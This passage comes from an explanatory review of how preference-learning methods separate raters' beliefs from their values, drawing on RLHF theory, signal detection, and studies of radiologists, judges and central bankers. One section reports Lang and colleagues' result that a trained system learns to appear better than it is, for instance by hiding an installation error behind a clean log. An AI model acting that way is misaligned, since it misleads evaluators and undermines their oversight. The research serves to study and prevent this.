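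Their first theorem is that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two. The proof takes one line, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward function and produces the behaviour regardless. Imagine a rater who rejects every reply that recommends a drug. At least three absurd accounts fit this rater perfectly:

- The rater wants nothing at all and rejects the recommendations by reflex.
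- The rater is perfectly rational and wants nothing except to make exactly the choices they make.
- The rater wants to make the opposite choice every time and always gets it wrong.

More observation doesn't help, since Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the system knows what the person would do in every situation. They also use an earlier result to show that whatever a system does without knowing the reward function, its loss under some reward function is at least half the worst possible loss.

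Most of their paper explains why the obvious response, preferring the simplest explanation, fails. They measure an account's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any planner and reward function that together account for the behaviour are enough to reproduce it, so the pair can't be much simpler than the behaviour itself. The absurd accounts are barely more complicated than the behaviour, which puts them among the simplest available, because a few lines of code can turn a description of the behaviour into a planner that repeats it or a reward function that rewards it.

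Favouring simple accounts also doesn't separate a sensible account from its mirror image. If a planner and a reward function fit the behaviour, so do the reversed reward function and a version of the planner that pursues the opposite of whatever reward it is given. This second account adds only two minus signs to the first. The choice equation from the first section has the same property, since flipping the sign of β and of every utility doesn't change the choice probabilities. Crowd-BT's mirror-image solution is another example.

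For the last step in their argument, Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the account most people would find reasonable is more complex than the absurd ones. Their best evidence is that a realistic account of human error needs a lot of detail. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security number changed what people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable planner would have to get the sizes of such effects right. They add that people don't even agree on what counts as an error. In a 1974 study, subjects gave different answers about which choices in a well-known puzzle were rational. The measure of simplicity also depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language that gives the right account the shortest code, but they would already have to know the right account. The mirror-image problem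 doesn't depend on the conjecture, and it is enough to show that simplicity alone can't recover what a person wants.

This result is broader than the exchange of belief for value, and the two need different remedies. The exchange multiplies values by p(s) / q(s), which is always positive, so it never turns a harm into a benefit. All four raters in the table dislike harmful recommendations. Armstrong and Mindermann's setting has no such limit, because the planner is unknown. A developer can rule out the perverse rater and the rater who acts by reflex by assuming that raters tend to choose what they expect to be better. But that assumption doesn't separate the four raters in the table, because they all choose sensibly given their own beliefs and values.

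### What modest assumptions have to supply

People constantly infer what others want, and their inferences often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann take this to mean that people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what mistakes they are likely to make. They hope a small set of such assumptions, which they call normative, would let a system learn the rest from data.

In their poker example, Alice holds a full house that only one possible hand could beat, and she calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and think that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and think that she will lose because he seems confident. They note that in practice we could tell which by watching how she plays when she knows Bob's cards. We would then know what she believes about his hand, so her play would reveal her goal. This test still assumes that she acts on what she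 knows and wants the same thing from one hand to the next.

Suppose a rater judges advice about ten drugs. The choices give one ratio for each drug, L × (1 − p) / p, which measures how much more the harm counts than the benefit. Without further assumptions, each ratio has two unknowns, L and the belief p. If the rater thinks the harm is equally bad relative to the benefit for every drug, there is one L and ten beliefs, which makes eleven unknowns for ten ratios. Each drug the developer adds brings one more ratio and one more belief, so there is always one more unknown than there are ratios.

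If L is the same for every drug, the developer can calculate it from one known belief and then work out the rater's other beliefs. Suppose the rater gives the first drug an 80% chance of being safe, and that drug's ratio is 0.75. Then L = 0.75 × 0.8 / 0.2 = 3, so a drug with a ratio of 3 must have p = 0.5, and one with a ratio of 12 must have p = 0.2. A second known belief lets the developer test the assumption that L is constant. If the rater gives another drug a 90% chance of being safe, its ratio should be 3 × 0.1 / 0.9, or a third. If its ratio is 1 instead, L would have to be 9 for that drug, so either the rater's values are not constant or the developer is wrong about one of the beliefs.

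Tsakas gives a similar example to the husband's problem, but with the roles reversed and a paralysed husband who may recover. Suppose his wife is indifferent to buying an insurance policy that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed. If money is worth the same to her whether or not he recovers, she thinks he has a 90% chance of recovering. If it is worth three times as much when he is well enough to enjoy it with her, she thinks the chance is 75%.

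Tsakas gets around this by introducing a second uncertain fact. The husband joins a drug trial in which he has a 50% chance of getting the real drug, and the wife bets on which treatment he got. Some bets pay only if he recovers, and others only if he doesn't. Because all the bets in each set pay in the same state of his health, it doesn't matter that money is worth more to her in one state than in the other. Suppose her bets show that she would put the chance that he got the drug at 60% if he recovered and at one third if he didn't. The only overall chance of recovery consistent with a 50% chance of getting the drug is 62.5%, because 0.625 × 0.6 + 0.375 × 1/3 = 0.5. She therefore believes that he would have a 0.625 × 0.4 / 0.5 = 50% chance of recovering on the placebo, which is also the chance she would have given him without the trial.

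The method still has to assume that she cares about his health and not about which pill he took. This is much easier to believe than the assumption that she values money equally whether he recovers or not. Tsakas compares the method to instrumental variables in econometrics, which researchers also use to replace an assumption they can't defend with one they can.

The reply to Armstrong and Mindermann therefore works in principle, but only if its assumption fixes a belief or a value independently of the other. Assuming that raters are roughly rational, or that their values are stable, doesn't do this, as the ten-drug example shows. There must also be data that could show the assumption is false. More choices of the same kind won't provide them, because every combination of beliefs and values that the exchange generates predicts those choices equally well. Some models have enough structure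 to recover values from raters with false beliefs, and a developer can also ask raters for their probabilities directly. Both approaches require knowing, from a source other than the choices, what at least some raters believed or wanted.

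## What assumptions let a model recover values from raters with false beliefs?

Different combinations of beliefs and values can lead a rater to the same choices, because those choices depend only on the product of the two. A developer can prevent this ambiguity by showing raters part of what actually happened, so they don't have to guess that part, or by finding out what they believe. Most models that use these approaches come from research on robots and software agents, where raters compare records of a system's actions instead of replies to a prompt.

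### Rewards so far and hopes for the rest

*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) considers raters who compare partial trajectories, short records of the actions a system took and the states it passed through. A reward function r describes the rater's values by giving each step a number. The record stops before the task ends, so the rater also has to guess what comes next.

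In their example, a robot should reach a treasure quickly and gets a reward of -1 for each step. Path A takes one step away from the treasure and ends at the left edge of a grid. Path B takes two steps toward the treasure. Most people would prefer B, but someone who believes that a robot leaving the grid on the left reappears on the right would prefer A.

Marklund and Van Roy compare three ways of scoring a path:

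- The partial return adds up the rewards so far. A scores −1 and B scores −2, so this formula predicts that raters favor A whatever they believe about the grid.
- The cumulative advantage, which Knox and colleagues proposed, adds up how far each step falls short of the best one available. This score reflects the rater's beliefs, but a developer can work back from it to the rewards only by assuming that those beliefs are correct. If the rater wrongly thinks the grid wraps around, a developer who knows better will infer that the rater wants the robot at the left edge for its own sake.
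- The bootstrapped return adds up the rewards so far and then adds V, the rater's own estimate of what will follow from the final state. V can be wrong.

With the bootstrapped return, the choice formula is

P(A over B) = σ( [rewards along A + V(end of A)] − [rewards along B + V(end of B)] )

Suppose the treasure is worth 10 and lies three steps from the end of B and six from the end of A. A rater who understands the grid assigns V = 7 to the end of B and V = 4 to the end of A, so B scores 5 and A scores 3. Another rater thinks the robot can get from the left edge, where A ends, to the treasure in one step. This rater assigns V = 9 to the end of A, so A scores 8 while B still scores 5. The first rater picks A 11.9% of the time and the second 95.3%, although they want the same thing.

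A developer can find the rewards by comparing paths that end in the same place. Suppose one path goes from square 1 to 2 to 4, and another goes from 1 to 3 to 4. V(4) appears in both scores and cancels out, so the scores differ by r(2) − r(3) for both raters. The developer can then find V by comparing paths with different ends. The exchange of belief for value doesn't affect r, because the rater saw the robot cross those squares and doesn't multiply their rewards by any probability. V still mixes beliefs with values, but the model treats it as one number per state and doesn't need to separate them.

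Marklund and Van Roy derive the general result from two axioms. The first is that the person prefers whichever complete future, or gamble over complete futures, has the higher expected total reward under some reward function. The second is that the person has a fixed belief about how the system will act and how the world will respond, and prefers one partial trajectory to another exactly when they prefer the future they expect from the first to the one they expect from the second. The belief can be false, but under it the starting point must not affect how often each state occurs in the long run.

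According to the theorem, some combination of r and V accounts for all of the person's choices between partial trajectories, and in every such combination, r ranks complete futures as the person would. Beliefs can shift r only by a constant, the average reward per step that the person expects, and adding a constant doesn't change the ranking. Marklund and Van Roy add imaginary states to extend the result to some people who violate the second axiom, such as those who ignore the future altogether.

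They tested the method on two simulated people who wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a 5-by-5 grid and stay there. One believed the robot could pass through a wall and come out on the opposite side, and so put a high value on every corner. The two people made different choices between short random paths, but the fitted model recovered the same reward function from both. When the paths in each pair ended on different squares, it took about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1, on a scale where rewards run from 0 to 1. Learning was faster when both paths in each pair ended on the same square, and slower when V was large.

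These simulated people chose exactly as the model assumes. The one with the false belief kept it even though the paths showed the robot staying put whenever it tried to cross a wall. Real raters would probably learn from seeing this, and Marklund and Van Roy list such learning as a possible extension.

They also work out what happens when the developer assumes the wrong formula. The table shows whether unlimited choices would lead to a reward function that matches the rater's values. In the middle row, the developer knows how the environment really works.

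| How the rater actually chooses | Developer assumes partial return | Developer assumes cumulative advantage | Developer assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cumulative advantage | Only if the rater's beliefs are correct | Only if the rater's beliefs are correct | Only if the rater's beliefs are correct |
| Bootstrapped return | No | No | Yes |

The bootstrapped return is the safest assumption of the three, partly because it includes the partial return as a special case in which V is always 0. It still fails if a rater with false beliefs judges each step by its advantage. The rater who believes in wraparound would then give a high score to a step off the left edge, and the model would treat that score as a reward. Marklund and Van Roy have no human data showing which row is realistic. They cite a 2017 experiment by Christiano and colleagues,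 in which reward functions fitted to people's choices included rewards that people expected later. This counts against the first row but doesn't decide between the other two.

Earlier researchers tried to infer goals and beliefs together, often from people's own actions. Reddy and colleagues (2018) assumed that people act badly because they misunderstand how their environment works, and estimated those misunderstandings. Marklund and Van Roy point out that an action alone doesn't show whether the person got what they wanted, whereas a choice between recorded paths reflects outcomes the person could see. They suggest that recorded paths may therefore let researchers separate goals from beliefs with weaker assumptions. Gong and Zhang (2020) inferred rewards and mistaken beliefs from people's ratings of such paths, but assumed that people rate a path by how far it departs from what they think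 is best, an assumption closer to the advantage formula.

### Why single chat replies are harder

The method needs paths that differ along the way but end in the same state. Comparisons of single chat replies don't offer this. The state after a reply is the conversation so far, which includes the reply, so two different replies never lead to the same state. Each reply has its own r and its own V, and the two always appear together:

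score of a reply = r(reply) + V(conversation ending in that reply)

In the drug example, r might cover how clear and polite the reply is, and V might cover what the rater expects to happen to the user afterwards. If the recommendation scores 1 point higher than the warning, the rater may prefer its style by 1 point and expect equally good results from both. Or the rater may dislike its style by 1 point and expect a result 2 points better. Adding a comparison with another reply also adds two unknowns, that reply's r and V.

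Software agents provide more of the variation needed. Two coding sessions can take very different steps and end with identical files. If a rater expects the same future from identical files, a preference for one session must come from the steps. But this recovers only how the rater values the steps. For medical advice, most of what matters happens after the reply, so the rater's concern for the user's health would be part of V, still mixed with beliefs about the drug.

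### Beliefs about what the system can do

A rater can understand the environment perfectly and still be wrong about the AI system. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road away from it. The cliff road is better for a car that drives perfectly but worse for one that sometimes swerves, so a rater's choice depends on how well they think the car will drive after training.

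In their formula, the advantage of an action is the total future reward the rater expects if the system takes it, minus the total the rater expects if the system acts in its usual way from the same state. Both totals depend on how the rater imagines the system will behave. With β as the rater's consistency parameter and γ as a number between 0 and 1 that gives later steps less weight, the formula is

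P(A over B) = σ( β × ( sum of γᵗ × advantageₜ along A − sum of γᵗ × advantageₜ along B ) )

where t counts the steps from 0. If the rater imagines a system that always acts as well as possible, this becomes the cumulative advantage model with discounting.

Suppose a safe action is worth 0, a risky one leads to a win worth 1 or a loss worth −1, β = 1, and there is no discounting. A rater who expects the system to win 70% of the time values the risky action at 0.4 and picks it 59.9% of the time. A rater who expects it to win 30% of the time values the risky action at −0.4 and picks it 40.1% of the time. A rater who expects it to win 70% of the time but thinks a loss is about 3.7 times as bad as a win is good also picks the risky action 40.1% of the time. The formula includes the rater's belief but provides no way to measure it, so it can't recover the rater's values on its own.

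Dandekar and colleagues instead ask how much harm a wrong belief can do. They compare the rater with one who has ideal beliefs, meaning beliefs that lead to the best system that training could produce from the given pairs. If the rater's estimate for one action in one state is off by δ, they prove that

expected total reward after training ≥ best achievable total − δ / (1 − γ)

With δ = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the loss is at most 5. The proof assumes that raters compare single steps without noise, that the trained system follows every choice, and that what it learns in one state doesn't affect its behavior in another. When there are several errors, Dandekar and colleagues replace δ with the largest one. This can understate the loss, because a rater who undervalues one action by 0.6 and overvalues its rival by 0.5 can reverse a true gap of 1. A developer also can't calculate the bound for a real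 project, because nobody knows the ideal beliefs, which Dandekar and colleagues describe as a theoretical reference point.

A simulation of a robot near a cliff suggests that labels are usually more useful when the rater knows how often the robot moves at random. When the robot never moved at random, labels from a rater who knew this gave an average return of 7.92, compared with 3.49 for a rater who thought it moved at random 10% of the time. When it moved at random half the time, labels from a rater who knew this gave −7.36. Labels from a rater who thought it never moved at random gave −8.45, because the robot learned to walk too close to the edge. But when it moved at random 10% of the time, the robot did better with labels from a rater who thought it never did (3.11) than with labels from one who knew the true rate (1.47).

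### Does a crash video change beliefs or values?

Dandekar and colleagues tested whether beliefs about a system affect real choices in a study of 259 people using simulated driving videos. They randomly assigned participants to three groups. One group first watched a car obey the traffic laws and overtake a slower car safely, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. All the driving in these clips was legal, but one clip in each pair showed faster driving that left less room for error. For example, in one pair the car either overtook a slow driver or stayed behind.

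Attention checks reduced the sample to 146 people, and the researchers then removed eight at random to leave 46 in each group. They kept only the answers in which people reported extremely high confidence, and averaged each person's answers. People who had seen the crash chose the cautious clip more often than people who had seen the safe drive (p = 0.015). Cliff's delta was 0.31, which means that if we drew one person at random from each of these two groups, the probability that the one who saw the crash was more cautious would be 31 percentage points higher than the probability that they were less cautious. Dandekar and colleagues call this a small effect. Neither group differed significantly from the control group (p = 0.229 for the crash video and 0.847 for the safe one), so we can't tell which video changed people's choices.

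The researchers assigned the videos at random, so the difference is good evidence that what people see of a system can affect their labels. It is weaker evidence that beliefs caused the difference. A crash video may make people think this car drives badly, but it may also make crashes feel worse, which would be a change in values. The researchers also asked people which skills the car should learn, and GPT-4 gave lower safety ratings to the written answers of those who had seen the crash video. But someone more worried about crashes in general might also ask for safer driving. A video of a different car crashing would help separate the two explanations, because it would be just as frightening but reveal little about the car in the clips.

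The filters also complicate the comparison, because people took the attention checks after the videos and had to report extreme confidence to pass. If a video changed people's confidence, it affected which people and which answers remained in the analysis. The study also compared average choices between groups and did not test the advantage formula against any other, so a different formula might describe these people better.

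### Raters who see only part of what happened

Lang and colleagues study beliefs about what the system has already done, as in their example of an evaluator who sees a clean log after a software assistant hides an error. If a developer ignores these beliefs and trains the system in the usual way, the system learns to look good. Lang and colleagues prove that, when a given outcome always looks the same to the rater, a system that falls short of the best possible one will appear to do better than it does, sacrifice some real performance to make a good impression, or both. Cluttering the output with verbose logs is an example of the second behavior.

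They then ask what a developer could learn by taking the rater's beliefs into account, and assume that the developer knows these beliefs exactly. Even this may not be enough. Suppose an installation can succeed, fail with the error hidden, or fail with the error shown. The rater sees a clean log in the first two cases and takes it to mean an 80% chance of success. Set the value of a visible failure to 0, and let x be the value of success and y the value of a hidden failure. If the rater picks the clean log over the error message 88.1% of the time and β is 1, the developer learns that

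0.8x + 0.2y = 2

The same feedback fits both a rater who values success at 3 and a hidden failure at −2, and one who values both at 2 and so doesn't mind hidden failures. Lang and colleagues call the set of differences between value assignments that fit the same feedback the *ambiguity*. They show that in some cases the only ambiguity is a harmless constant added to every value, while in others it is large enough for the trained system to do arbitrarily badly.

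In the example, one more kind of observation removes the ambiguity. Suppose the assistant sometimes prints a warning, which the rater takes to mean a 50% chance of success. If the rater picks the log with the warning over the error message 62.2% of the time, then 0.5x + 0.5y = 0.5. The only solution to this equation and the earlier one is x = 3 and y = −2.

Knowing raters' beliefs could show whether they disagree because of those beliefs or because of their values. A security engineer who has the same values as the other rater, but takes the clean log to mean only a 40% chance of success, would be indifferent between it and the error message, since 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × (−2) = 0. A developer who knew both raters' beliefs could solve for each person's values separately and find that they match. Assuming shared values and solving the two raters' equations together would take less effort, but the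 model then couldn't detect a difference in values.

A mistake about the rater's beliefs can be worse than ambiguity. If the developer wrongly thinks the warning reassures the rater, so that the rater believes the chance of success is 90% instead of 50%, the second equation becomes 0.9x + 0.1y = 0.5, and the solution is x = −1 and y = 14. The developer would conclude that the rater dislikes successful installations and strongly likes hidden failures, even though the model would still fit these two choice rates perfectly.

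### Features that a rater misses

Nobody can write down a probability for every possible sequence of events, and raters don't think that way. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, therefore describe beliefs in terms of features. Their belief model has four parts: a list of features the rater cares about, the actual strength of each feature in everything the system might do, the strength the rater believes each feature has in everything they see, and any limits on what the rater's values could be. The rater's score for an observation is

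weight of feature 1 × its believed strength + weight of feature 2 × its believed strength + …

The true value applies the same weights to the actual strengths. A developer who knows the belief model can therefore find the weights from the scores, then use them to find the true values.

In one of their examples, a child called Alice scores four stories. The features are rule-breaking, non-linear storytelling, scariness and moral lessons.

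| Story | Rule-breaking | Non-linear | Scary | Moral | Alice's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The only weights that fit are −2, 2, 1 and −1, so Alice likes non-linear and scary stories and dislikes rule-breaking and morals. Outside knowledge can replace some of the data. If the developer knew that a child's weight for scariness is always the negative of the weight for morals, the developer would not need the third story.

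However, Alice gives scores, while preference data contain only choices. The weights −3, 1, 0 and 1 would raise all four scores by 1, so Alice would make the same choices between these stories, but the new weights would mean that she likes moral lessons. Lang and Forré note that an added constant is sure to be harmless only if the feature strengths have the same total in every observation and in everything the system might do. Here the totals are 2, 2, 2 and 5, so they don't meet this condition. A fifth story with only a moral would show which weights are right, because story 2 would score 2 points higher than it with the original weights and only 1 point higher with the others.

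In general, ambiguity remains if some change to the weights would alter the true value of something the system could do without altering any of the rater's scores. It disappears if the actual features of each thing the system could do are a weighted sum of feature combinations the rater believed they saw. Some uncertainty about the weights is harmless. For example, if an assistant never writes code with security vulnerabilities, the rater's weight for vulnerabilities makes no difference.

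Lang and Forré describe an evaluator who misses a vulnerability in an otherwise valid program and notices none in the other programs. We then can't infer from the scores how much the evaluator dislikes vulnerabilities, and even a reward model that favors them would fit the scores perfectly. Adding one program in which the evaluator notices a vulnerability removes the ambiguity, even though the evaluator still misses the first one.

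This works only if the developer knows which vulnerability the evaluator missed. Suppose the evaluator's weights are 2 for validity and −3 for a vulnerability, and the developer has already learned the 2 from other programs. The program with the overlooked vulnerability scores 2. If the developer wrongly assumes that the evaluator saw the vulnerability, this score implies that its weight is 0. A program with a vulnerability the evaluator does notice would score −1, which implies a weight of −3. These weights contradict each other, so the developer would at least learn that some part of the model is wrong. The developer in the installation example couldn't detect the error this way, because there were two equations for two unknowns and no third equation to check the solution against.

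Lang and Forré show that a developer who doesn't know a rater's beliefs exactly can replace the true model of them with a broader one, if the broader model can reproduce every combination of values and scores that the true one allows. If the broader model leaves no ambiguity about the rater's values, the developer still recovers the right ones. But it leaves at least as much ambiguity as the true model, so the developer may need more varied examples or stronger assumptions about values. The theorem also requires the broader model to include the true one exactly. Lang and colleagues have a robustness result for their own version, but Lang and Forré leave an approximate version of their theory to future work.

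To build such a model, they suggest using the internal activations of a capable language model as the features. To model the rater's beliefs, a developer could give the language model only what the rater saw, use an earlier and less capable version of it, or prompt it to think like a typical human evaluator. They call this the most speculative part of their proposal and have not tested it. The prompt also assumes a single set of typical beliefs, so if two raters disagreed because they believed different things, the model would attribute the disagreement to their values.

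## Does knowing the true outcome separate skill from values?

The models in the previous section require information about what a rater believed, but it is often easier to find out what was true. A developer can run a program, look up a date or wait to see whether a forecast comes true, and then compare each rater's choices with the result. This comparison measures how well a rater tells good replies from bad ones, separately from how cautious the rater is. But caution depends on both what the rater expects and what the rater values, so knowing the outcome does not fully separate beliefs from values.

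### Sensitivity and threshold

Signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists developed in the 1950s for tasks such as spotting aircraft on radar, splits a yes-or-no judgement into two parts. Suppose a rater has to flag harmful replies. The rater forms an impression of how harmful each reply is, which we can write as a number x. This number is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and its mean is 0 for harmless replies and a higher number, d′, for harmful ones. The rater flags a reply if x is above a threshold c.

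The *sensitivity* d′ measures how well the rater tells the two kinds of reply apart. The *threshold* c says how much evidence the rater demands before flagging. Together they determine how often the rater flags harmful replies (the hit rate) and harmless ones (the false-alarm rate):

hit rate = Φ(d′ − c)

false-alarm rate = Φ(−c)

As before, Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a number, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. A developer who knows which replies were harmful can calculate the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, and from them c = −Φ⁻¹(false-alarm rate) and d′ = Φ⁻¹(hit rate) − Φ⁻¹(false-alarm rate).

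The table applies this to three raters. A neutral threshold lies halfway between the two averages, at d′/2, where an impression is equally likely to come from either kind of reply.

| Rater | Harmful replies flagged | Harmless replies flagged | Sensitivity | Threshold | Neutral threshold | Correct if half the replies are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 84% | 16% | 2 | 1 | 1 | 84% |
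| Second | 97.7% | 50% | 2 | 0 | 1 | 74% |
| Third | 69% | 31% | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 69% |

The second rater can tell harmful replies from harmless ones as well as the first, but flags on weaker evidence. The third rater has a neutral threshold and half the sensitivity. Judged by accuracy alone, the second rater still looks more like the third than the first. Retraining might help the third rater, while the second may only need to hear that false alarms matter too.

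Developers can estimate both rates from the test questions they use for quality control, if the questions include both harmless and harmful replies. Even with 100 replies of each kind, the estimate of the first rater's sensitivity could be off by about 0.4 in either direction.

If researchers later established which drugs were harmful, they could also better explain why three raters in the earlier example disagreed with the other seven. If the three were pharmacists, they would have rejected more of the harmful drugs than the seven, without rejecting more of the safe ones. If they shared the seven's knowledge but feared harm more, they would have rejected more of both. If they were skimming, they would have done worse than the seven on harmful drugs, safe drugs or both.

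### Why a threshold still mixes belief with value

A low threshold looks like a sign that the rater cares a lot about harm. Whether it is depends on how common the rater thinks harm is. Let q be the share of replies that the rater expects to be harmful. A rater who wants to keep the expected cost of errors as low as possible should set the threshold at

best c = d′/2 + (1/d′) × log( (1 − q)/q × cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss )

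The belief q and the two costs appear only as a product, so we can't recover them separately from the threshold. For the second rater, with d′ = 2 and c = 0, the odds the rater assigns to harm multiplied by the relative cost of a miss must equal 7.4. This rater may expect half the replies to be harmful and consider a miss 7.4 times as bad as a false alarm, or may expect 88% of them to be harmful and consider the two errors equally bad.

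The first two raters may have the same values and disagree only because they hold different beliefs about how common harmful replies are. If both consider a miss nine times as bad as a false alarm, the first rater's threshold is consistent with believing that 10% of replies are harmful, and the second's with believing that 45% are.

The developer can learn from the outcomes how many replies were harmful, but the rater may have expected a different number. If the true share of harmful replies is 10% and the developer assumes that the second rater knew this, the formula implies that this rater considers a miss 67 times as bad as a false alarm, when the real figure is nine.

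Skill affects the best threshold too. Take two raters who both expect half the replies to be harmful and both consider a miss twice as bad as a false alarm. With a sensitivity of 2, the best threshold is 0.65, and the rater flags 91% of harmful replies and 26% of harmless ones. With a sensitivity of 1, the best threshold is −0.19, and the rater flags 88% and 58%. The less skilled rater flags more replies overall but misses more of the harmful ones. Anyone who looked only at the number of flags would think this rater was stricter, even though both raters agree about how bad each error is.

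### Radiologists and the patients they missed

*Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill* (Chan, Gentzkow and Yu, 2022) found a similar pattern among radiologists reading chest X-rays for pneumonia in the US Veterans Health Administration. Researchers had usually attributed such differences between experts to preferences alone. On that view, a radiologist who diagnoses more pneumonia is just more worried about missing it.

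This study could check diagnoses against outcomes for only some patients. If a radiologist finds no pneumonia and the patient is diagnosed with it within days, the radiologist probably missed it. Patients whom the radiologist did diagnose cannot be checked this way, because they are treated whether or not they need it. Chan and colleagues therefore rely on quasi-random assignment, in which patients are assigned to radiologists regardless of how ill they are, so every radiologist at a hospital sees about the same share of patients with pneumonia.

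Suppose two radiologists each read 1,000 X-rays, and each has the same number of patients with pneumonia. The first diagnoses 110 patients and misses 10 cases, while the second diagnoses 150 and misses 30. If each has 100 patients with pneumonia, the first finds 90 of them and makes 20 false diagnoses, while the second finds 70 and makes 80. The true number is unknown, but it must be between 30 and 120, because the second radiologist missed 30 cases and the first diagnosed or missed at most 120. For any number in that range, the first finds 20 more true cases and makes 60 fewer false diagnoses, so the first must be more skilled. Chan and colleagues describe this kind of result when they say that skill and preferences may be "partially identified", meaning that the data limit the possible values without fixing them.

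If radiologists differed only in their thresholds, those who diagnosed more would miss fewer cases. In the real data, those who diagnosed more also tended to miss more. Chan and colleagues estimate that differences in skill explain 39% of the variation in diagnosis decisions. They also estimate that radiologists consider a miss worse than a false alarm, so the less skilled ones, like the less skilled rater above, diagnose on weaker evidence.

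The evidence for differences in skill is strong because it depends mainly on the random assignment and the follow-up records. The estimate of how radiologists weigh missed cases against false alarms also depends on how common they believe pneumonia is. A radiologist who overestimates how common it is can set the same threshold as one who has the right figure but worries more about missing a case.

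### Judges and central bankers, without outcomes

Nobody can look up whether a Supreme Court ruling was correct. Iaryczower and Shum (2012), in *The Value of Information in the Court*, tried to separate information from ideology anyway, using cases from the 1953 to 2008 terms in which all nine justices voted. They assumed that the law favors one side in each case, that each justice gets an independent impression of which side that is, and that all the justices start with the same prior belief about how likely the plaintiff is to be right.

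The model's parameters are identified from how often the justices agree. Nine votes can form 512 patterns, and the simplest version of the model has only 19 unknowns (two voting probabilities for each justice, and the prior). The method wouldn't work with a single justice, because one voting rate can't determine three unknowns.

This first step is essentially Dawid and Skene's model with two labels. It excludes the mirror-image solution by assuming that each justice is at least as likely to vote for the plaintiff when the law favors the plaintiff as when it doesn't. In the second step, which is new, Iaryczower and Shum treat the two voting probabilities as a hit rate and a false-alarm rate, and convert them into a sensitivity and a threshold with the formulas above. For one kind of economic case between private parties, they estimate that Justice Thomas voted for the plaintiff 93.3% of the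 time when the law favored the plaintiff and 11.0% when it didn't, which gives a sensitivity of 2.7. For Justice Stevens, the estimated rates were 82.2% and 15.7%, which give a sensitivity of 1.9.

Their main result is that, about 44% of the time, justices vote differently than they would have without information about the particular case. This suggests that ideology alone doesn't determine most votes, but we can learn little from it about how good the information is. Under their formula, a justice with no bias and an even prior would score 50% even if their impressions of the case were nearly worthless, because those impressions would still determine every vote.

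Because the model has no record of which decisions were correct, a justice whose votes vary a lot and often put them in the minority gets a low estimate of precision. Iaryczower and Shum concede that this seems to penalise "maverick" justices, and they control for the characteristics of cases and justices to reduce the problem. A justice with an unusual legal philosophy could still look badly informed if those controls don't capture the philosophy, just as a careful rater with rare tastes looks unreliable. And if all nine justices made the same mistake, the model would treat their decision as correct.

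The estimates also depend on how the analyst specifies the first step. FORRT's *The Value of Information in the Court*, an entry in a public record of replications, lists a 2015 reanalysis that reproduced the calculations but questioned their robustness. The original version lets a justice's traits and a case's features influence votes separately. In the theory they interact, because justices with less precise information should rely more on the shared prior. The reanalysis found that omitting these interactions can affect the estimates.

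*Preferences or private assessments on a monetary policy committee?* (Hansen, McMahon and Velasco Rivera, 2014) applies the two-step method to the Bank of England committee that sets interest rates. The committee has five internal members, who are Bank executives, and four external experts. At least one member dissented in 64% of the 142 meetings between June 1997 and March 2009. The hidden fact is whether economic conditions call for the higher or the lower of the two rates under discussion. The researchers inferred this fact from the votes rather than checking the votes against later inflation. They estimated the members' shared starting belief with the help of a Reuters survey of 30 to 50 economists and the prices of interest-rate options.

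Internal members had more precise information, with a sensitivity of about 2.6 against 1.9 for external members. They also seemed more hawkish, meaning more averse to setting rates too low. The estimated preference parameter θ, which runs from 0 to 1 with 0.5 as neutral, was 0.65 for internals and 0.34 for externals. Under these estimates, if both groups start out thinking that the two states are equally likely, an internal member votes for the higher rate 94% of the time when it is right and 15% when it is wrong, compared with 71% and 10% for an external member.

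Hansen and colleagues also calculate that about 30 neutral non-experts with a sensitivity of 1 would be needed to match five internal members. A developer might therefore be able to use many ordinary raters instead of a few specialists, but the calculation assumes that the raters' errors are independent, and 30 people who share a misconception are not much better than one.

### Robust estimates of skill, fragile estimates of values

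Neither of these two studies can tell a member's values from a prior belief that differs from the group's. Hansen and colleagues say openly that such beliefs would be "impossible to distinguish" from preferences in their model. Their voting rule contains the sum

log(θ / (1 − θ)) + log(q / (1 − q))

where q is now the member's prior probability that the higher rate is right. Swapping the values of θ and q leaves the sum unchanged. Internals and externals with the same neutral preferences would therefore vote exactly as estimated if internals began a meeting 65% sure that the higher rate was right and externals began it 34% sure. A member might hold such a belief because of the economic model they use, and Hansen and colleagues accept that a model which usually recommends higher rates can't be told apart from hawkish preferences. When Iaryczower and Shum tried to give each justice a separate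 prior, the estimates behaved poorly, so they went back to a shared one.

The preference estimates also depend on how the analyst assumes people vote. A sincere voter chooses the option that looks better given their own information. A strategic voter reasons that their vote matters only if the others are evenly split, and treats that split as further evidence. For the Bank of England committee, the estimated gap in θ between internal and external members is 0.30 assuming sincere voting and 0.02 assuming strategic voting.

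The estimates for the justices change even more. For one kind of basic-rights case between 1994 and 2004, if the justices voted sincerely, their votes imply that they needed to be 45% to 52% sure that the law favored the plaintiff before ruling that way. If they voted strategically, the same votes imply that 16% to 18% was enough. So the justices were either close to neutral or strongly biased towards plaintiffs, depending on how they voted. In both studies, the estimates of sensitivity are the same under either assumption.

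Sincere voting is probably the better assumption for raters, who seldom know how others have judged a pair. It also predicted held-out votes slightly better in Hansen and colleagues' tests, by 1.4 to 3.3 percentage points. But the assumption of a shared prior is harder to defend for raters than for the committee, because committee members all get the same staff briefings every month, while raters rely on whatever they happen to know.

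### Which preference data have outcomes?

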